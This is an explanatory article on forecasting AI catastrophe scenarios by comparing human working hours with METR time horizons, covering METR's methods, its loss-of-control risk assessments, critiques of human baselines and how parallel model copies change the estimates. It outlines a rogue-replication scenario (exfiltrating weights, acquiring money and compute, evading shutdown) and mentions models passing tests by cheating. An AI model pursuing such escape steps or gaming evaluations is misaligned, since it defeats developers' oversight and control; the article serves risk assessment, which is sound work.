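# Where human working time is a poor measure of difficulty in AI catastrophe scenarios

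## What does it mean to measure a scenario step in human hours?

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how AI systems could cause harm on a vast scale. In one familiar version, an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers and keeps running where nobody can shut it down. In another, AI systems speed up AI research so much that people lose the ability to supervise the result. Forecasters often estimate how soon such a scenario could happen using a unit from ordinary project planning, the hour of skilled work.

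The forecaster divides the scenario into scenario steps, each a task that AI systems would have to accomplish for the catastrophe to happen. In the escape scenario, these might be getting the system's files out of the developer's network, earning money, renting computers and staying hidden. The forecaster then estimates each step's human working time, meaning the hours of active effort a skilled person would need to finish it, excluding waiting and sleep. These hours are compared with the time horizon of the best AI systems, which is the human working time of tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. If a step would take a person 300 hours and the best systems have a time horizon of 40 hours, the step is probably out of reach today. The forecaster uses the growth rate of the time horizon to estimate when AI systems will be able to complete it.

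### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI side of the comparison usually comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit that introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of a thirtyfold gain, takes eight hours. Software scores every answer.

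METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals to do timed attempts, called human baselines. The first version of its task suite used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years of relevant experience on average. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two attempts of one hour and four hours therefore give a human working time of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), where an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had no usable baseline and estimated the time themselves.

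The number of hours a step takes depends greatly on who is being timed. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer in the same position. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' success fitted the contractors' times better. So two forecasters can, in good faith, give hours that differ tenfold for the same scenario step because one pictures a veteran and the other a capable newcomer. The newcomer's hours are the right ones to compare with a METR horizon.

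AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it take many actions in a row. Each model attempted every task eight times in the original study and six times in METR's later practice. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, and they re-score the clear cases as failures.

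That leaves a cloud of points, with a human working time and a success rate for each task, and METR fits a logistic curve through it. With times on a doubling scale, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the task's human working time, h is the system's time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope governs how quickly success falls away on either side. Each time the human working time doubles, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) drop by β. The fitting procedure looks for the pair of values, h and β, that best matches the recorded runs.

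METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes. These two points fix the curve. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39, and 162 minutes is 2.43 doublings of 30 minutes, so the log-odds fall by about 0.57 with each doubling of task length. The chance of success is then roughly 29 percent for an eight-hour task and 16 percent for a twenty-hour task. The system therefore sometimes completes tasks well beyond its horizon and sometimes fails tasks well inside it. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, a large difference for a forecaster who cares about reliability.

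### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI system works alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. The calculation does not use the agents' time.

The 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon describes a group of tasks of similar length, not each task in the group. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster considering a particular scenario step cannot tell from the hours alone which third it would fall into.

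The time horizon also doesn't measure how many jobs AI systems could do or, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out, how likely an AI takeover is. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and drawn mainly from three technical fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Strictly speaking, then, the time horizon is a software horizon, and a forecaster who compares it with a step consisting of persuasion or laboratory work is using a figure from another field.

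Even within software, the figure does not carry over directly to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. By then the best public models had horizons of about a work week on METR's tasks. The logistic curve for a model with that horizon and a slope like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would give about 90 percent success on a three-hour task.

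### The figures at the end of 2026

METR presented its latest measurements, from a revised set of tests, on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

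The doubling time, the number of months it takes for the best systems' horizon to double, has fallen since METR first published it. METR (2026) found a shorter doubling time in January, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

| Measurement | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (interval 166 to 240) |
| METR, January 2026 suite | since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
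| METR, January 2026 suite | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update, from Faisal | recent models | about 3.6 months, or 110 days |

A forecaster can estimate the wait by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings between the horizon and the step. If the step takes 320 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, and the horizon is 40 hours, the gap is three doublings, so in about eleven months AI systems should have an even chance of completing the step. If the forecaster wants 80 percent reliability and assumes the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long, another 2.3 doublings add a little over eight months.

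The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few such tasks were left for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had then.

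Longer tasks remove that ceiling, but hiring experts to spend weeks on a test is slow and expensive. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take a person eight hours or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of tasks in the whole suite have expert estimates instead of measured times. Faisal writes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. For long scenario steps, the forecaster is therefore comparing an expert's guess about hours with a horizon that is also based largely on expert guesses.

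The choice of tasks also affects the estimated time horizons. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of the much older GPT-4 fell by more than half. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examines how uncertainty about human times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

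These errors have a fairly small effect on a forecast because growth is exponential. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by a little over four months, and a tenfold mistake in the hours shifts it by about a year. This tolerance for error is a strength of the method, and it holds for any step whose difficulty rises with the hours. It gives no protection where the hours are a poor guide to difficulty, because the forecaster then can't know whether to correct by a factor of two or ten thousand.

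### How METR has used horizons to judge risk

METR has based formal risk judgements partly on this comparison. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 as a step forward in assessing whether a model, or its near successors, posed "a risk of catastrophic loss of control". The later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max repeated the assessment and gives the full reasoning.

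METR considered two developments that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise setting off an explosion in capability. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR then estimated what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later. It started from the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and drew many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate from its data. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally for some time before the release. Taking a value near the top of the resulting range gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other projection methods, METR settled on an upper bound of 20 hours.

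To show what a 20-hour horizon rules out, METR listed longer software tasks that such a system would still fail more often than not, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a service for running language models that survives hardware failures. METR argued that a system that could not reliably do those things was unlikely to automate nearly all of AI engineering or to hold stolen resources against police and fraud investigators. It added that agents had generally done better on its tests than in messier real settings, so the horizon probably overstated the danger. It therefore judged the risk of takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over the following six months to be very low.

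METR never wrote down how many hours rogue replication would take a skilled person. Its claim that 20 hours was below the necessary level rested on expert judgement, supported by experience of what earlier agents could do. The conclusion was reasonable for its date, partly because agents' time horizons seemed to be well short of 20 hours. A year later, horizons had reached about a work week, so a forecaster can no longer dismiss a threat because it needs more than 20 hours of work, and has to say how much more and of what kind.

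METR's newer work on risk measures the acceleration of AI research more directly. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this pace was again measured by scores on well-specified tests.

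### Three assumptions behind the comparison

Assigning a number of hours to a scenario step assumes that one person's connected effort can represent the step. METR designs its tasks to fit this assumption. Each is a single piece of work in which later parts depend on what the worker learned earlier, and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Scenario steps don't necessarily have this structure. A step listed at two thousand hours might be a year in which one engineer gradually learns a system, or two thousand unrelated one-hour searches, and the forecaster's table shows the same figure for both.

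The comparison also assumes that what takes people longer is harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a reason to expect this: the agents of the time struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single action. If so, more actions mean more chances to fail, and human time is a rough measure of the number of actions. Across METR's software tasks, human time tracks difficulty for AI systems well on average but only loosely for single tasks. But a step can also take people a long time for reasons that have little to do with the number of connected actions, since they may read slowly, tire, or need years of study before they can begin. A short step can also require a judgement that an experienced person makes in minutes and an AI system gets wrong.

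Finally, the method assumes that a system able to supply the effort can complete the step. This is nearly true of METR's tests, where the materials are already on the computer, nobody else has to agree to anything, and a failed run can be repeated. Outside the test, a step may depend on a delivery or on gaining a stranger's trust. It may require practised manual skill, or allow only one attempt before somebody notices. Human working time excludes waiting by definition, so the table lists a step with ten hours of effort and eight months of delay as ten hours, and a work-week horizon makes it look as though AI systems could already do it.

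## How well do human hours predict where AI systems fail?

Comparing a step's hours with a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. The slope, β in the formula above, measures how strongly the two are related. On METR's software tasks it averages about 0.6, so each doubling of human working time divides the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). A system with a 50 percent chance of success on a one-hour task then has about a 35 percent chance on a two-hour task and 23 percent on a four-hour task.

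If the slope relating success to task length were zero, a system would succeed as often on month-long tasks as on minute-long ones, and no task length would mark the limit of its abilities. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, sets a minimum slope of 0.25, at which the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.28 each time task length doubles. METR considers the relation too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if more than half the models on a benchmark have slopes below this minimum.

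When the slope is shallow, a small error in the measured success rate causes a larger error in the estimated horizon. Suppose a test puts a system's success rate at 55 percent when the true rate is 50. The horizon would come out 26 percent too long with a slope of 0.6 and 74 percent too long with a slope of 0.25. A shallow slope also means that tasks must get much longer before success drops from 80 percent to 50, five times longer at 0.6 and 47 times longer at 0.25.

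### What METR found on nine benchmarks

For the July 2025 study, METR's researchers chose nine existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions and mathematics contests to operating a computer by sight. Each had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. Where the researchers had scores for single tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, they estimated the horizon and the slope together. Some benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce, so for those they assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would give the published score.

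Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where the system works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40- to 100-fold gap adds 19 to 24 months to a forecast. The ratio is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark of this kind, and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OSWorld's creators traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A click takes a person about a second, so estimates of human hours would not have revealed this obstacle.

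Video length was a poor predictor of whether models answered questions about the video correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, accuracy would fall to 50 percent only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any in the benchmark. METR then checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relation by testing another model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the segments needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires about as many steps as a question about a short one.

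Price was no better a predictor. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with the fees clients paid. This surprised METR, since fees should roughly follow engineers' hours and the work resembles METR's own tasks. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original horizon paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

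Video length and price are stand-ins for human working time, and these cases show that a plausible stand-in can have almost no connection with difficulty. A forecaster estimating a scenario step is likely to rely on similar ones, such as the number of files to read or the usual budget for such a project. Even actual human working time can become a poor predictor of difficulty as systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the failures of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but predict those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. When a system can answer most of the questions, the few it still gets wrong may be hard for reasons unrelated to how long they take people. On METR's software tasks and in competitive programming, however, the slope was about the same for weak and strong models.

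A steep slope also doesn't prove that length causes failure. Competitive programming had a slope much higher than 0.6, and METR suspects that its longer problems are harder in other ways too. A forecaster can use length to predict failure as long as longer tasks are also harder in those other ways, but a step in a catastrophe scenario may be long without being harder in those ways.

### Workplace tasks and a much flatter curve

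The broadest evidence from outside software comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example in text. People with experience of the job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9. The main analysis counts a rating of 7 or more as success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also reported how long each task takes a person, usually between one and ten hours.

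Success fell only slightly with task duration. A tenfold increase in duration lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling. That slope is one-seventh of the slope on METR's software tasks and a third of METR's minimum. At this slope, a tenfold increase in duration lowers the success rate from the average of 60 percent to about 53 percent. At the slope on METR's software tasks, the rate would fall to 17 percent.

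A horizon calculated from such a flat curve is nearly meaningless, as can be seen from Mertens and colleagues' equations. The fitted curve crosses 50 percent at roughly 100 hours if answers need only be minimally sufficient, at about two and a half hours if they must be as good as an average worker's, and at a fifth of a second if they must be better than that. The success rates at these three standards are 60, 50 and 27 percent, which is a far more sensible description of the same answers.

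The same arithmetic turns a modest gain in success rate into a large gain in task length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 to 70 percent. With a slope of 0.08, that rise amounts to a fortyfold increase in the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, so Mertens and colleagues report that this length doubled every 2.7 months. That is close to METR's recent doubling times, but the similarity is little evidence that a worker would have noticed the same change in both fields.

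Differences between the kinds of task probably explain much of the difference between the slopes. On METR's tasks, a mistake in one action can ruin everything that follows. If a task needs n dependent actions and the system gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The models in Mertens and colleagues' study produced written answers, and GPT-4 had screened the tasks to keep those where a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent. A report may take a person a day to write because it is long, even though its paragraphs depend little on one another.

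The grading also differs. METR's software checks whether a program works, so one wrong line can fail an otherwise correct program, while a worker reading a long document may miss an error or forgive it. But leniency alone can't explain the flat curve, because the slope was slightly flatter when Mertens and colleagues counted only superior answers as successes.

Pooling 41 models may also have flattened the curve, because averaging the curves of weak and strong systems produces a flatter curve than any of them has alone. But in analyses that allowed for differences between models, occupations and raters, the slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.25 per tenfold increase in task duration. Newer and older leading models also had almost the same slope. Errors in the reported durations flatten the curve too, but they would have to account for more than four-fifths of the variation in those durations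 to reduce a slope of 0.6 to 0.08 on their own.

The slope also varied by job family. It was between 0.14 and 0.39 per tenfold increase in about half of the families and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the rest. Even the steepest slope is equivalent to only 0.12 per doubling.

Figures from OpenAI's own research staff suggest that human hours predict failure in real work too, not just in tidy tests. The October 2026 success rates given earlier, 46 percent and then 35 percent for tasks twice as long, imply a slope of about 0.46. In March the rates were 23 and 13 percent, which implies 0.69. These slopes rest on only two groups of tasks with estimated human times, but they are close to METR's.

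| Data | Slope per doubling | Odds of success fall by a factor of | Increase in task length that takes success from 80 to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research tasks, March 2026 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4 times |
| METR, software tasks | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 times |
| OpenAI, research tasks, October 2026 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 8 times |
| METR, minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 1.28 | 47 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, steepest job family | 0.12 | 1.12 | 3,600 times |
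| Mertens and colleagues, all tasks | 0.08 | 1.08 | 140,000 times |

Even at OpenAI, the kind of work mattered at least as much as the hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. With a slope of 0.46, it would take a fortyfold difference in task length to produce the gap between 79 and 25 percent. Some of that gap may exist because monitoring tasks are shorter.

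In a catastrophe scenario, this suggests that human hours predict AI failure better for a long chain of engineering work, such as building and maintaining software on stolen computers, than for drafting plans or persuasive messages. For a writing step, a measured success rate on similar writing is more useful than an estimate of how long the writing takes.

### Uneven difficulty within METR's own tasks

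METR's fit assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that converts human time into difficulty:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

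Here α is the ability of each AI system, while β and f are the same for all systems. The curve can be steeper in some places than others, but it can't slope downward, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. In the fuller model, single tasks and families of related tasks can also be harder or easier than their length suggests.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths vary in difficulty, but on average a 25-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

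Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any scale of this kind. A scale passes the first, predictiveness, if time predicts difficulty at all. Take two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes. If the gap between those horizons is meaningful, the second system should do clearly better than the first on both 4-minute and 15-minute tasks. In METR's data, the difference is small at every task length. A scale passes the second test, comparability, if equal ratios of time are equal steps in difficulty, so that going from 4 minutes to 15 is as hard as going from one hour to four. The range from 4 to 15 minutes fails this test too. Across the whole suite, however, they found that human time strongly predicts difficulty.

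To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of fitting, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curves had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same answers.

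The flat stretch matters little for scenario steps, most of which are far longer than half an hour. But similar irregularities could lie beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people about 30 hours. If a forecaster extends the straight line from 30 hours to a 300-hour step, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies that AI systems will take about a year to get from one to the other. If the true curve is flat over that range, systems that can do the 30-hour work can already do the 300-hour work, and the forecast is a year too late. If the curve is twice as steep, and ability keeps rising at the same rate, AI systems will take about two years.

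Existing data cannot settle which model of AI progress is right. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. All four matched the results about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Errors in the human times

The recorded human times may also be wrong. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argues that METR's timing data are too poor to support its graph. Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, for which METR recruited engineers mostly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin calculates that each task had only about three successful human attempts, often by the same people. METR also paid by the hour, so engineers earned more if they worked slowly.

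The payment scheme gave engineers reasons to work both slowly and quickly. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, and anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task. The fastest received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging four hours, an engineer paid $100 an hour would earn another $100 by working an extra hour but risk losing the $400 bonus for being fastest. Nobody has shown that hourly pay lengthened the times overall.

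*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes other faults that make the recorded times too short. Engineers could abandon a task when they were making no progress, METR usually stopped them after about eight hours, and the average includes only successful attempts. If half the engineers need six hours for a task and the other half would need twelve, the recorded time is six hours.

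In the January 2026 post, Kwa accepted much of this. He wrote that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, timing top engineers instead of METR's contractors would shorten the times, and counting a failed attempt as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen them. He argued that METR cared most about the growth rate, and that random errors in single times barely affect the trend because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Errors that grow with task length are an exception, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longest tasks had no baselines, and if METR's staff consistently misjudged how long those take, METR could have misread how much progress sped up in 2025.

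ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports Kwa on random error. METR treats each human time as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler accounted throughout the calculation for uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks that nobody completed. This widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14 percent and barely changed the doubling times. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. Measured in the hours of any one kind of worker, horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

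Random errors in estimates of human time cancel out across METR's 228 tasks, but a forecaster assessing one step of a scenario has only one estimate, so any error in it remains.

Witkin also objects that AI systems may have memorized some answers, since about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. A METR research note (2026) partly answers this by showing that most models' horizons stay about the same when the 15 percent of tasks that are public are removed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40 percent because it had done very well on a few public AI research tasks, though METR considered those results legitimate. The remaining private tasks may still include some whose solutions are well known.

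Witkin's remaining objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Naam estimated the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026. Using the companies' own figures, Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80 percent success on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's data give task lengths 33 to 41 times longer. As Naam notes, experts in a field can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR times, so part of the gap comes from measuring different people's hours.

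METR's nine-benchmark study found similar growth in several fields, which might seem to support the trend. Witkin replied on Transformer, the site that published the critique, that many of those human times were annotators' guesses and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. Shared faults like these weaken the agreement between growth rates as evidence for the trend. They don't undermine the finding that video length and price failed as predictors, because both are known exactly.

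### Whether time is a measure of difficulty at all

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions using human hours as the unit. Lewis observes that counting the tasks each system passes nearly reproduces METR's horizons, with every additional 6 percentage points on the suite corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. Steady gains on the test thus become exponential gains in hours. Lewis attributes this to people taking exponentially longer as a problem gets harder for them. For example, Lewis expects to answer a times-table question much faster than a child who has not memorized the table, but to need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics, vastly longer than a mathematics doctoral student would need.

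Treating the horizon as a literal measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which would make one update a larger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each system an ability score that doesn't need converting into time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, which fits Lewis's account.

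Lewis grants that the exponential reading is defensible, since employers pay for labor by the hour and a system that does tasks twice as long might fairly count as twice as productive. Whether or not a doubled horizon means doubled ability, a scenario forecast requires only that human hours predict AI success in a stable way, as they mostly do on METR's software tasks.

Another part of the argument does affect forecasts. If the time a task takes depends on the gap between its difficulty and a person's ability, the task has no fixed duration. The difference in times between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code fits this view. Lewis expects this to distort the level of the time horizon more than its growth, as long as the people timed stay about the same. That condition is harder to meet with the longer tasks METR has added since 2025, because few people can do them and many of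 their times are estimates.

Lewis also suspects that the speed-up in 2024 came partly from how METR combined its sets of tasks. The shortest quarter of the tasks are single actions that take people up to 30 seconds, and most of the rest are longer HCAST tasks. A small improvement in single actions compounds over a long chain of them, so success on HCAST tasks should rise faster as ability improves. Steady progress would then appear to accelerate as systems moved from the single actions to the HCAST tasks. The acceleration on METR's chart appears at about that point.

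Passing more short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. If the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its 50 percent horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. METR had identified the same sensitivity to very easy tasks in its March note. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and as much as doubled their 80 percent horizons.

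Kwa's post, published seven months before Lewis's, mainly argues that the growth rate is the sound part of the work, but Lewis's argument about the join puts that rate in doubt. Kwa stood by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months and reaches one working month in 2030. Starting from a horizon of one work week in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would move that date to mid-2027. If Lewis is right, the change of pace in 2024 is poor evidence that growth will speed up again. The recent doubling time is still better for long software steps, because METR measured it on similar tasks.

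## What happens when a step can be divided among many copies?

Suppose a step in a scenario takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person, and the best AI systems have a time horizon of 40 hours. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecaster would expect AI systems to have an even chance of completing the step about 20 months from now, after 5.6 doublings. But the step might consist of reading 2,000 unrelated technical reports, an hour each, to find one measurement. An operator could then give one report to each of 2,000 copies of a model and have the answer the same day, about 20 months earlier than forecast.

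The same reasoning explains METR's rule that a thousand separate one-hour problems are still a one-hour task. METR wouldn't count a search through ten million words as a long task either, since anybody could split it among many workers. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before. The search through the reports is a divisible step, meaning workers can do the pieces separately with little need to know what the others found. For such a step, the forecaster should compare the time horizon with the length of one piece.

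It also matters whether the step needs one piece to succeed or all of them. The search succeeds as soon as one copy finds the measurement, but rewriting 2,000 program files in another language succeeds only if every file works. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, a system with a 40-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 96 percent of the time, so if each file is a one-hour task, about 80 of the 2,000 would be wrong. An estimate of how long it takes to rewrite one file doesn't include the work of finding and repairing the faulty ones.

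### The work of joining the pieces

Finding the faulty files is one example of work that belongs to no single piece. People on a large project also have to agree how their parts will fit together, notice when two parts conflict, and test the whole. A forecaster who estimates the hours for each piece separately can easily leave this work out and so underestimate how hard the step is.

Frederick Brooks, who managed development of an operating system for IBM's mainframes in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because newcomers need training and partly because more people have to keep one another informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. That is 45 pairs for a team of 10, 4,950 for a team of 100 and 499,500 for a team of 1,000. If every pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each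 member of the team of 10 talks for a little over two hours a week, and each member of the team of 100 talks for almost 25. In a team of 161, these conversations fill each member's 40-hour week.

Organizations avoid this by sending most communication through managers. A team of 100 workers with one coordinator needs only 100 links, but everyone may have to wait for the coordinator.

Even when communication costs nothing, some work has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with several processors, gives the greatest possible gain in speed:

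speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q / n)

Here q is the share of the work that workers can do at the same time, and n is the number of workers. If 95 percent of the 2,000-hour step is divisible, 100 workers can finish it 16.8 times as fast as one worker, and 1,000 workers can finish it 19.6 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it more than 20 times as fast, because the other 100 hours of work can't be divided.

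Amdahl's law is about speed, but those 100 hours also matter for whether AI systems can do the step at all. If they form one connected effort, they are the hours to compare with the time horizon. The same total of 2,000 hours can then lead to very different forecasts:

| Make-up of the 2,000 hours | Longest connected piece | Wait until AI systems have even odds on that piece | Time for 1,000 workers at human speed |
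|---|---|---|---|
| One connected effort | 2,000 hours | 20 months | 2,000 hours |
| 100 connected hours and 1,900 separate one-hour pieces | 100 hours | 5 months | 102 hours |
| 2,000 separate one-hour pieces | 1 hour | none | 2 hours |

These figures still leave out coordination overhead, which *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured in teams of up to five copies of the same model. Each team had to complete 20 small programming jobs, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. In one version, 18 of the jobs were independent of one another. In another, 10 formed a chain in which each job depended on the one before. In the most sequential version, 16 depended on other jobs.

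As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained the most speed when the jobs were independent and almost none when most jobs depended on other jobs. Speed-ups on the independent jobs were mostly below Amdahl's limit, although those for teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below it.

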